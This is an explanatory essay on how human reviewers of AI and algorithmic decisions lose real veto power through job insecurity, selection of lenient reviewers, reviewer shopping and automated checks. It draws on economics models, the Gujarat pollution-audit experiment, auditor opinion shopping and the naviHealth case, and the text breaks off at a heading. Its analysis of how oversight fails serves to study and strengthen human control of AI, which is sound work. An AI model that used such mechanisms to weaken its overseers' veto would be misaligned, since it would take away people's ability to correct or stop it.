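# Replaceable Human Overseers and the Loss of Veto Power in AI Pipelines

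## What power does a human overseer of an AI system have?

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person supervises an automated system and has the authority to correct or stop it. Doctors check diagnoses that software suggests, bank staff check credit scores, and moderators check posts that a filter has flagged. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. An overseer's actual power to intervene varies between workplaces and depends in part on how easily the organisation could replace them with another person or a machine.

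Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person got. Job centre advisers saw the result and had the authority to change it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes how advisers were hindered by too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. In some offices, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

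The adviser is an overseer, or reviewer, which means a person whose job includes approving, rejecting or changing what an automated system proposes. A pipeline is the sequence of steps from the system's output to its effect on the job seeker, and it is an AI pipeline if the system uses AI. The adviser is a "human in the loop" because the category takes effect only after the adviser acts. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and a veto is the power to stop an output from taking effect. Some rejections do not last, because a manager can reverse them or a colleague can work around them. A surviving veto is a rejection that nobody undoes, and only this kind helps the job seeker.

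### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The Polish adviser had formal authority but lacked real authority.

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who proposes a project. Each can spend effort on finding out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because a choice of her own might turn out worse. That gives her αB on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far the two want the same thing. Her expected payoff is:

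E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort

Rubber-stamping a subordinate's proposals without reading them is sensible for a principal who knows little, but it gives the subordinate real authority even though she keeps the right to overrule him. Overload and urgent deadlines lead her to approve more decisions this way.

A person who reviews an AI system's output has the right to overrule it but little time to become informed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

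However, Aghion and Tirole's principal can act on what she knows without harming herself, while a reviewer is an employee who may have reasons to approve a recommendation they know is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes in an overseer's authority the ability to override without harming their career, even where the employer measures throughput. By this standard, a Polish adviser whose manager prohibited overrides lacked authority, regardless of what the regulations allowed.

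### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A job-centre adviser overseeing an AI system, for example, could fall short on any of these. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

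Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The adviser lacks it if the software ignores corrections or the office routinely discards them. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and identify what would reduce it. The EDPS reports that the Polish system presented its results in ways that made it hard to judge whether they fitted the individual case, so an adviser with full power to change a category might not have known which categories to change.

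Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Overseers can lose it when they are exhausted at the end of a long queue or when the work is so dull that their minds wander. Finally, overseers have fitting intentions when they want to do the job properly. An adviser lacks them if he cares more about avoiding conflict with the manager than about getting the client's category right.

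Sterz and colleagues adopt a sense of moral responsibility that requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an overseer who lacks any of them cannot fairly be blamed when something goes wrong. Organisations assign responsibility to such overseers anyway. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* of arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and so create an illusion of control.

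A reviewer who would lose their job for rejecting an output still has causal power if the rejection would stop it, because the option is real, however unattractive. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to explaining where fear for one's job fits in this scheme. It treats the overseer as a target for attack and argues that threats and coercion undermine self-control, because somebody else then steers the person's actions, while bribery undermines fitting intentions. The attackers it considers are mostly criminals and hostile states, but its diagram of an oversight system also places management above the overseer, with the right to intervene. An employer who lets it be known that frequent rejecters do not stay long is using something between a threat and a bribe. Sterz and colleagues name sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including time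 pressure, motivation and conflicts between roles. Job security is not on their list, which they say is incomplete.

### Ways to replace an overseer

Fear works on the reviewer's will. Replacement itself goes further and removes the causal power, and an organisation has several ways of doing it.

The simplest way to get around a human overseer is to have someone else review the decision, which doesn't require firing anyone. If staff can engage in reviewer shopping, taking a rejected proposal to other reviewers until one approves it, they have replaced the original reviewer for that case. An organisation can also move the work to another contractor or site. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that large technology companies often outsource content moderation to subcontractors. A company that lets such a contract lapse replaces a whole workforce without judging any individual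 reviewer.

An automated check, which is software that approves or blocks an action in place of a person, can take over gradually. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes through with no human involved. Otherwise a person chooses, and in some versions may choose only from the set. The method improves accuracy on certain tasks, which is a fair reason to adopt it, but the reviewer, while still in the job, sees fewer cases.

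An organisation can also keep the same overseer and change the standard they apply. Suppose an adviser keeps moving people with long illnesses out of the category that gets the least help. The ministry could redefine that category to include these people. The adviser can still reject a wrong classification, but these classifications are now correct by definition. The change is hard to spot afterwards because the staff and software look the same, and the fall in overrides looks like better performance by the algorithm.

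Replacing overseers is dangerous when it depends on how often they say no, but replacing them on a fixed schedule can be a safeguard. The EDPS relays a proposal by the Oxford researcher Johann Laux to rotate overseers or limit their terms, so that they do not grow too close to the organisation they check. A reviewer whose term ends on a fixed date, with no prospect of renewal, gains nothing by approving more. The EDPS also recommends that a second person review critical decisions.

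### Two causes of rubber-stamping

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS cites the figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement. The figure is consistent with a tool that was usually right, with officers who did not look closely, and with officers who looked, disagreed and let the score stand.

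Officers who did not look closely would be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. There is good evidence for this bias. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and they were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. Sterz and colleagues point out that the habit is partly rational, because attention is more useful elsewhere when a system rarely fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

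A reviewer whose job is insecure sees the error but lets it pass because rejecting it looks dangerous. Gaube and colleagues separate two stages at which oversight can fail, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring depends on whether the reviewer gets the relevant information, notices it and reads it correctly. Intervention depends on the reviewer's authority and willingness to take a risk, and on the downsides of intervening.

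Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, can be used to measure the difference between an inattentive reviewer and an insecure one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses it to study AI models that audit other models, defines two terms. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer tells flawed recommendations from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting a recommendation. An inattentive reviewer has low sensitivity, while an insecure reviewer has normal sensitivity but a very demanding criterion.

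An example shows how similar the two can look. Suppose 1,000 recommendations arrive, 100 of them flawed, and the strength of the evidence against the recommendations follows the usual bell curves. The d′ values and criteria behind this table are invented for illustration.

| Reviewer | d′ | Flawed recommendations rejected (of 100) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 900) | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
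| Attentive and secure | 2.0 | 84 | 143 | 227 |
| Inattentive | 0.5 | 9 | 28 | 37 |
| Insecure | 2.0 | 31 | 6 | 37 |

A manager who counts rejections could not tell an inattentive reviewer from an insecure one without already knowing which recommendations were flawed.

### The assumption that operators have authority to decide

The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that human operators have the authority to decide. It says operators may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data, or may fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may also hold back when they don't expect to have a good explanation.

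The paper's example is Ofqual, the exams regulator for England. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the main school exams at about 16 and 18, using each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and this disproportionately affected students from disadvantaged backgrounds. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

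This is a clear case of oversight without authority, but it is a poor example of overseers being afraid to use a veto, because the advisory group had no formal right to stop the algorithm. The Polish job centres are a better example, since the advisers there had that right and some managers forbade them to use it.

Other evidence in the paper shows that employers' priorities shape what reviewers do, but it doesn't establish fear as the reason. In experiments on hiring and lending decisions by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. They may have been afraid or may have shared the company's aims. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019,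 performance targets rewarded the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

Robodebt also suggests that pressure can produce inattention. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal has reason to become informed only because she has the authority to act on what she learns. Without that authority, she has no reason to look. Research has been slow to follow this up. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish algorithm, argues that earlier work concentrated on caseworkers' cognitive limits and neglected the policies and organisations around them. The case for automation bias therefore rests on controlled experiments, while the case for insecurity rests mostly on individual scandals and reasoning about incentives.

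### What training and better interfaces can fix

The usual remedies try to change what the reviewer notices. Trainers can show reviewers examples of the system's failures, which the EDPS says can reduce automation bias. An interface can prompt reviewers for their own judgement before displaying the machine's. Airport-style X-ray screening software inserts fictional threats unpredictably and immediately shows operators whether they caught each one.

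A clearer screen does not change what happens to reviewers after they reject a recommendation. A reviewer who is already sure the recommendation is wrong does not need one. It may help a reviewer who is only half sure a little, because rejecting a glaring error is easier to defend to a manager than rejecting a subtle one, but it does not change the manager's attitude.

Ditz and colleagues recommend training against coercion, but much of what they list under that heading is procedures for escalating a threat and secure channels for whistleblowers. These give reviewers a way to report threats, and a course that taught them to resist pressure without providing one would leave the risk with them. The EDPS places the responsibility on the employer, stating that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding the system.

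*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, describes the AI Act's article on human oversight as having a "singular focus" on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of this bias. A supplier can meet that duty through design and documentation, but it does not employ the overseer and has no say over who keeps the job.

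## How does the threat of replacement change what a reviewer blocks?

An employer can use its power over who keeps a reviewing job in ways that let more harmful outputs through. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may hold back from blocking outputs (deterrence). Strict reviewers may leave and be replaced by more lenient ones (selection). Staff may also take a rejected case to another reviewer (shopping). The worked examples below use invented numbers.

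### Deterrence

Consider a case manager at a health insurer who can block an algorithm's recommendation to end a patient's care. She often cannot be sure that the recommendation is wrong. Let q be the chance that it is harmful and B the value she puts on stopping a harmful one, whether out of conscience, professional pride or fear of liability. Blocking is then worth q × B to her on average. It also adds d to her risk of dismissal, and dismissal would cost her L in lost pay and the effort of finding other work. She blocks when:

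q × B > d × L

In other words, q has to be above d × L / B. Suppose that B is $4,000 and L is $50,000.

| Added risk of dismissal (d) | Expected cost of blocking (d × L) | She blocks if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | 25% |
| 6% | $3,000 | 75% |
| 10% | $5,000 | 125%, so she never blocks |

At an added risk of 10%, she approves even a recommendation she knows is harmful, because stopping it is worth $4,000 to her and costs her $5,000. Her ability to spot bad recommendations is the same in every row, and only her criterion changes.

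These figures suit a rare and conspicuous decision. A reviewer who blocks hundreds of cases a year cannot face an extra 2% risk from each, because she would soon lose her job. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of d × L to B, so it is still 25% if each block adds 0.02% to her risk and stopping a harmful case is worth $40 to her. The relevant d is the risk she believes she runs. A single dismissal that colleagues attribute to frequent rejections could raise it for a whole team, and legal protection against dismissal could lower it.

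The idea that employers use dismissal to control what they cannot watch comes from labour economics. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, note that employers cannot observe workers' effort without cost. The threat of dismissal would not motivate workers who could immediately find an equally good job, so imperfect monitoring makes some unemployment necessary in equilibrium. Pantuosco and Parker (2005), in *The Determinants of Shirking*, describe how the real cost of losing a job, L in the formula above, gives people a reason to work when nobody is looking.

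In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers are diligent because they can lose their jobs for shirking. A reviewer's employer can easily count the cases she blocks, but needs an expensive second review to find out whether she checked them carefully. If he dismisses people based on the count, the threat of dismissal makes reviewers less strict instead of more diligent. Higher pay does not solve this by itself. It raises L, the loss from being dismissed, which makes a reviewer more careful if people are dismissed for carelessness but more compliant if they are dismissed for blocking.

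L also depends on how many other people could do the job. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) make this point about a leader's supporters in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. In their model, a leader needs the backing of a winning coalition of W people, drawn from a larger group of S people, the selectorate, who have an institutional say in choosing leaders. Coalition members receive private benefits, such as contracts or patronage. A member who defects to a challenger may lose these, because the challenger can pick a different coalition after taking power. The defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S. If W is 10, that chance is one in two when S is 20 and one in a hundred when S is 1,000.

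A large pool of substitutes makes a leader's supporters more loyal, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a norm of loyalty. It also lets the leader stay in office while doing less for them. A reviewer has less power than these supporters because she cannot bring her employer down by withdrawing support, but her situation is otherwise similar. If thousands of people could do her job, she is unlikely to find a comparable one after being dismissed, and her employer can replace her with little trouble.

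### Selection

A workforce can become more lenient even if no reviewer fears being replaced. Suppose five reviewers handle equal numbers of similar cases and block 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of them. The average is 30%. If the employer replaces the two strictest with people who each block 20%, the average falls to 20%, even though no reviewer has changed how they judge cases.

A manager can produce the same effect without dismissing anyone. If the manager keeps all five reviewers but sends every case to the three most lenient, the average is again 20%. Strict reviewers tend to be slower if each rejection requires a written explanation, so a company that renews the contracts of its fastest reviewers may be selecting for leniency without knowing it.

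Someone with access to individual reviewers' records could tell selection from deterrence. Deterrence makes the same reviewer block less than she used to, while selection changes the mix of reviewers and leaves each one's blocking rate stable. The remedies also differ, because promising the remaining reviewers that they can speak freely will not bring back the strict ones.

Neither the old average nor the new one shows whether the decisions are good. The reviewer who blocked 50% may have caught harmful cases that her colleagues missed, or she may have blocked many sound ones, in which case replacing her is ordinary good management.

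### Shopping

Shopping for a reviewer who will approve a case reduces how many cases are blocked, without replacing any reviewer or changing anyone's opinion. Suppose each reviewer blocks a given case with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, and staff may try three reviewers. The case stays blocked only if all three reject it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, compared with 60% for a single reviewer.

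Independence is a strong assumption because reviewers of the same case see the same evidence and often follow the same guidelines. If they always agreed, a second or third reviewer would never change the outcome, and 60% of cases would stay blocked. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of the cases are clearly bad, and each reviewer blocks them with probability 0.9. The other half are open to dispute, and each reviewer blocks them with probability 0.3. A single reviewer still blocks 60% of cases overall.

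| Reviewers tried | Independent judgments | Half clear, half disputed cases | Identical judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 60% |

In the mixed example, 73% of the clearly bad cases are still blocked after three tries, compared with fewer than 3% of the disputed ones. Shopping does the most damage where competent people disagree, and these may be the cases where an organisation most needs a human opinion.

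The calculation also assumes that staff approach reviewers at random, but people who work together soon learn who is lenient. In the selection example, a team that goes straight to the most lenient of the five reviewers gets 90% of its cases approved on the first try. A reviewer who knows about an earlier rejection might be more cautious, but she might also conclude that somebody important wants the case to go through.

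### When a veto binds the owner

A veto binds the person or company that controls the pipeline, here called the owner, only if the owner would lose more by removing the reviewer than it would gain by going ahead. Otherwise the owner does better to remove the reviewer than to obey her.

Replacing a reviewer can take a lot of work. The Competition Commission's *Switching costs*, a paper from a UK inquiry into the market for company audits, lists what discourages companies from changing auditors. Managers, finance staff and the audit committee have to spend time running a tender, choosing a new auditor and teaching it about the business. The new auditor also has to fit its work into the company's reporting year, and managers are busier at some points in that year than at others.

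Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer blocks a product launch worth $100,000 to the owner. Replacing the reviewer would cost $150,000: $40,000 to hire and brief a successor, $50,000 for the delay, and $60,000 in expected penalties and bad publicity. That is more than the launch is worth, so the veto holds. Now a vendor offers an automated check for $10,000 that can start the same day. The owner no longer has to pay for hiring or delay, so the replacement cost falls to $70,000 and the owner gains by replacing the reviewer. If the expected penalties and bad publicity had been $120,000, the veto would have held even if the software were free.

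Repeated vetoes can also lead an owner to replace a reviewer when no single veto would. If the owner expects ten more rejections, each of a project worth $20,000, the total loss of $200,000 justifies spending $150,000 on a replacement. A reviewer who blocks repeatedly is therefore at greater risk of being replaced than one who blocks once, even if the single block was expensive.

The number of people whose approval the owner needs also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000 to spend on either private rewards or a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs the support of 10 people, she can give each of them $100, which they prefer to the public good. If she needs the support of 100, she can offer only $10 each, and they prefer the public good. By the same reasoning, an owner who needs one compliant reviewer can win that person over with a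 bonus or a contract renewal, while an owner who needs approval from many independent reviewers may find it cheaper to fix the problem they object to.

The automated check can weaken a reviewer even if the owner never dismisses her, buys the check, or threatens to buy it. Once she knows that the owner could install it, she has reason to think that blocking is riskier than before. If her estimate of d rises from 2% to 6%, her threshold rises from 25% to 75%, as the table on deterrence shows. If other employers can buy the same software, comparable jobs become scarcer and L rises too.

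Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that the check can also reduce the reviewer's real authority if it gives the owner information. With the owner as principal and the reviewer as subordinate, the reviewer has real authority only when she is informed and the owner is not. The probability of this is (1 − E) × e, where E is the owner's chance of being informed and e is the reviewer's. Suppose the reviewer is informed 80% of the time and the check raises the owner's chance of being informed from 20% to 70%. The reviewer's real authority then falls from 64% of decisions to 24%, though nobody's formal rights change.

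The reviewer also has less reason to study the cases. In the model, the subordinate's expected payoff is:

E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − the cost of his effort

Here b is the subordinate's benefit from his preferred project, and β is the share of it that he gets on average when the principal chooses hers. His effort benefits him only through the middle term, which grows by (1 − E)·b per unit of e. In the example, this reward falls from 0.8b to 0.3b. A reviewer who responds by studying less is informed less often, so her real authority falls below 24%. The owner may then take her poor performance as a reason to automate the job.

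Aghion and Tirole do not discuss automated checks, and the principal in their model learns either the exact truth or nothing. In practice, an automated check can give a wrong result with a high confidence rating. An owner who relies on such a check takes real authority away from the reviewer without being any better informed.

### Owners who want accurate decisions

Many owners have reason to like rejections, although the mechanisms above assume that they dislike them. A bank that approves bad loans loses its own money, so it should worry more about losing an honest credit officer who spots them than about the delay she causes.

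This objection is right under certain conditions. Let G be the owner's profit from a case that turns out harmless and H the owner's own loss from one that turns out harmful. If a reviewer blocks a case with a chance q of harm, the owner's expected gain from going ahead anyway is:

(1 − q) × G − q × H

The gain is negative when q is above G / (G + H). The veto then binds even if replacing the reviewer costs nothing, because the owner agrees with it. If G is $10,000 and H is $90,000, the owner should welcome any rejection where the chance of harm is above 10%. If the owner bears only $9,000 of the damage and other people bear the rest, the threshold rises to 53%. The total harm is the same, but the owner now wants to overrule rejections where the chance of harm is between 10% and 53%, which he would have welcomed if he bore all the damage.

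An owner with a large H also has reason to penalise approvals that go wrong. The earlier reviewer, whose risk of dismissal rises by 6% if she blocks, does so only when the chance of harm is above 75%. If approving a case that later proves harmful also adds 10% to her risk of dismissal, she compares q × (B + 10% × L) with d × L, and her threshold falls to 33%, even though she is as replaceable as before.

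Aghion and Tirole give another reason for restraint. A principal who is likely to overrule her subordinate discourages him from gathering information, so she can gain by leaving him alone on matters he understands better than she does. She may give him formal authority, or keep it and build a reputation for intervening only when the stakes are high for her.

Erosion should therefore not occur where the owner bears enough of the harm, the reviewer's rejections are accurate, and the owner can see that they are. Timing also matters, because a manager who expects to change jobs within two years has little to gain from avoiding a harm that takes five years to appear. Whoever decides whether to keep the reviewer must also share the owner's interest, which is doubtful if their bonus depends on how many cases go through. These conditions are most likely to fail when the harm falls on outsiders, such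 as patients or people who live near a factory.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best experimental evidence on reviewers whose clients can replace them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. The auditors cannot block production, but the regulator can fine or close a plant based on their report, so reporting a violation is similar to a rejection.

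The rules already allowed the regulator to strip dishonest auditors of their certificates and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant was estimated to cost about 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped the measurements. Rotation had not fixed this because a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one.

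Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The other plants kept the old system as a control group. At the treatment plants:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment;
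- auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some control plants, so they could compare reports with actual pollution in both groups. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air. In the repeat readings, 59% of plants exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

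The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. In the treatment group, 39% of the auditors' figures for suspended particles still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Because some audit firms worked in both groups at once, Duflo and colleagues could check whether the treatment had simply attracted more honest firms. Reports from the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. When they also adjusted for actual pollution, the difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that auditors responded to incentives and that selection does not explain the result.

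The treatment plants also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of control plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants probably cut pollution where they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The regulator used its harshest penalties in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

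The result fits the theory, but it does not isolate the effect of replaceability. The treatment changed who chose the auditor, who paid the fee, how large it was and how often the auditor's work was checked, and it later added a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. A reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired if readings were repeated but plants kept choosing their own auditors. Assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements without an adequate fee.

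Some of the evidence suggests that the bonus and the surprise checks also mattered in their own right. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Tentative evidence suggests that audit firms that had recently experienced a surprise check also reported more accurately at the control plants, which could still replace their auditors. To measure the effect of replaceability alone, an experiment would have to keep fees, checks and bonuses the same in both groups and change only who picks the auditor.

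Auditors in the treatment group could still be replaced. Plants could no longer dismiss them, but the regulator could withdraw their certificates, and auditors may have expected to lose future assignments if they reported badly. They now answered to people who wanted accurate readings, which is consistent with the objection that replaceable reviewers can be honest if the person with power over them wants the truth. Duflo and colleagues also note some evidence that, even under the old system, a reputation for accuracy let auditors charge more.

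### Companies that change auditors

Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, and regulators have worried for decades about opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion. Researchers cannot see what opinion the old auditor would have given if it had stayed. Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, found no general improvement, and concluded that opinion shopping did not work.

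In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) argues that these studies went wrong by leaving out companies that kept their auditors. He estimates each company's chance of getting an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. A company behaves like an opinion shopper if it makes the choice with the lower risk, whether that means keeping a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998. The figure depends on how well his model predicts the opinion each company would have received if it had made the other choice.

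Lennox also found that audit committees, the groups of directors who are supposed to supervise the choice of auditor, were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that had disapproved. Managers may have pushed these members out, or the members may have resigned to avoid being associated with the decision.

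Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied the method to a type of opinion that became mandatory for many American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The auditor must say whether a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors in its accounts, are effective, and must give an adverse opinion if there is a serious weakness. Using data from 2005 to 2011, Newton and colleagues found signs of successful shopping, mainly in cities where audit firms compete closely. This fits the theory of the loyalty norm, since competition gives the client more substitutes. Among companies that dismissed their auditors, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the reporting period, when a client can better predict the opinion. Newton and colleagues add that judging how serious a weakness is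 takes a lot of discretion. In the shopping example above, discretionary cases were also the ones that rarely stayed blocked.

An auditor that issues an adverse opinion can lose business even from clients who did not receive it. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied the local offices of audit firms and excluded clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion themselves. For each additional adverse opinion an office issued, its number of clients grew 2.2% less over the next year and its fees grew 6.1% less.

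Audit firms seem to pass the pressure on to individuals. In *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025) found that partners who gave an adverse opinion were significantly more likely to be moved to other clients. They also had lower fees and less prestigious work for at least three years. The effect was stronger when the client was important to the local office. Partners who took over a client with an existing adverse opinion and repeated it were not penalized, so the penalty seems to be for issuing the first adverse opinion rather than for working with a troubled client.

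These partners didn't have to be fired to be penalized for the opinion. Their fees grew 9% less on average across their clients, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. Deterrence would start with penalties like this, and selection may follow. CFO Dive also quotes the researchers' concern that such treatment may discourage auditors with a more critical mindset.

It is less clear whether companies that switch auditors get more lenient audits, though some evidence suggests that they do. CFO magazine reports that among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the opinion shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Lenient Auditors?* found that companies made more accounting changes that raised their reported income after switching auditors, and that those that did so were more likely to have to correct their accounts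 later.

Other companies appear to want a better audit. *Auditor Realignments Accompanying Implementation of SOX 404 ICFR Reporting Requirements* found that companies with adverse opinions were more likely to dismiss their auditors, but also more likely to move to one of the four largest firms or to an industry specialist. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* studied companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm and got better opinions on whether they could stay in business. These companies tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms, and they reported higher-quality earnings than companies that did not shop for opinions.

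When a company switches auditors and gets a more favourable opinion, the new auditor may have been lenient and missed a problem, or may have been better and corrected a mistake. Researchers can sometimes tell which by checking whether the company later failed or had to correct its accounts. Similarly, an employer who replaces a strict reviewer of an AI system and sees rejections fall would have to check what happened in the cases the new reviewer approved.

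## What happens to reviewers who disagree with an algorithm?

American health insurers employ nurses, therapists and doctors to decide whether to pay for care, and some of these reviewers work from an algorithm's prediction. The evidence about them comes from leaked documents, former employees and court filings. These sources describe how managers respond to disagreement in more detail than the audit studies do, but they cover few people, and the companies dispute much of the evidence.

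### NaviHealth and the predicted discharge date

NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. The US government funds these private plans as an alternative to traditional Medicare, its insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated the company in four articles based on internal documents and interviews with mostly former staff.

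NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It estimates how much therapy the patient will need and how long they will stay in a nursing home, and produces a target discharge date. In June 2019 it estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

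A reviewer can have good reasons to depart from such a prediction. It reflects the average stay of similar patients, so it will often be too short for people who are sicker than average. Past stays also depended on more than health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that some patients leave nursing homes because they cannot afford to stay. However, several former employees found nH Predict helpful and objected only to how managers applied it. The tool also addressed a real problem, since nursing homes had made money for decades by keeping patients longer than necessary.

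Two groups of clinicians handle each case. Care coordinators, also called case managers, are mostly nurses and therapists who collect the medical records, run the algorithm and follow the patient's progress. Medical directors, who are physicians, make the final decision to stop paying. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) reports about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. Coordinators may approve more care but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether the care is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director.

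On paper, coordinators can approve more days if they think the predicted date is too early, but those who spoke to Ross and Herman said that the company refused most of their requests to extend a stay, when they dared to make them. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were cutting off patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. A supervisor told staff that one physician who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". When employees repeatedly tried to extend care, managers questioned whether they needed retraining.

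A senior manager at naviHealth said that the company had not known of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case. If the complaints are accurate, the people who knew the patients best could object, but their objections had no lasting effect.

### A target of less than 1%

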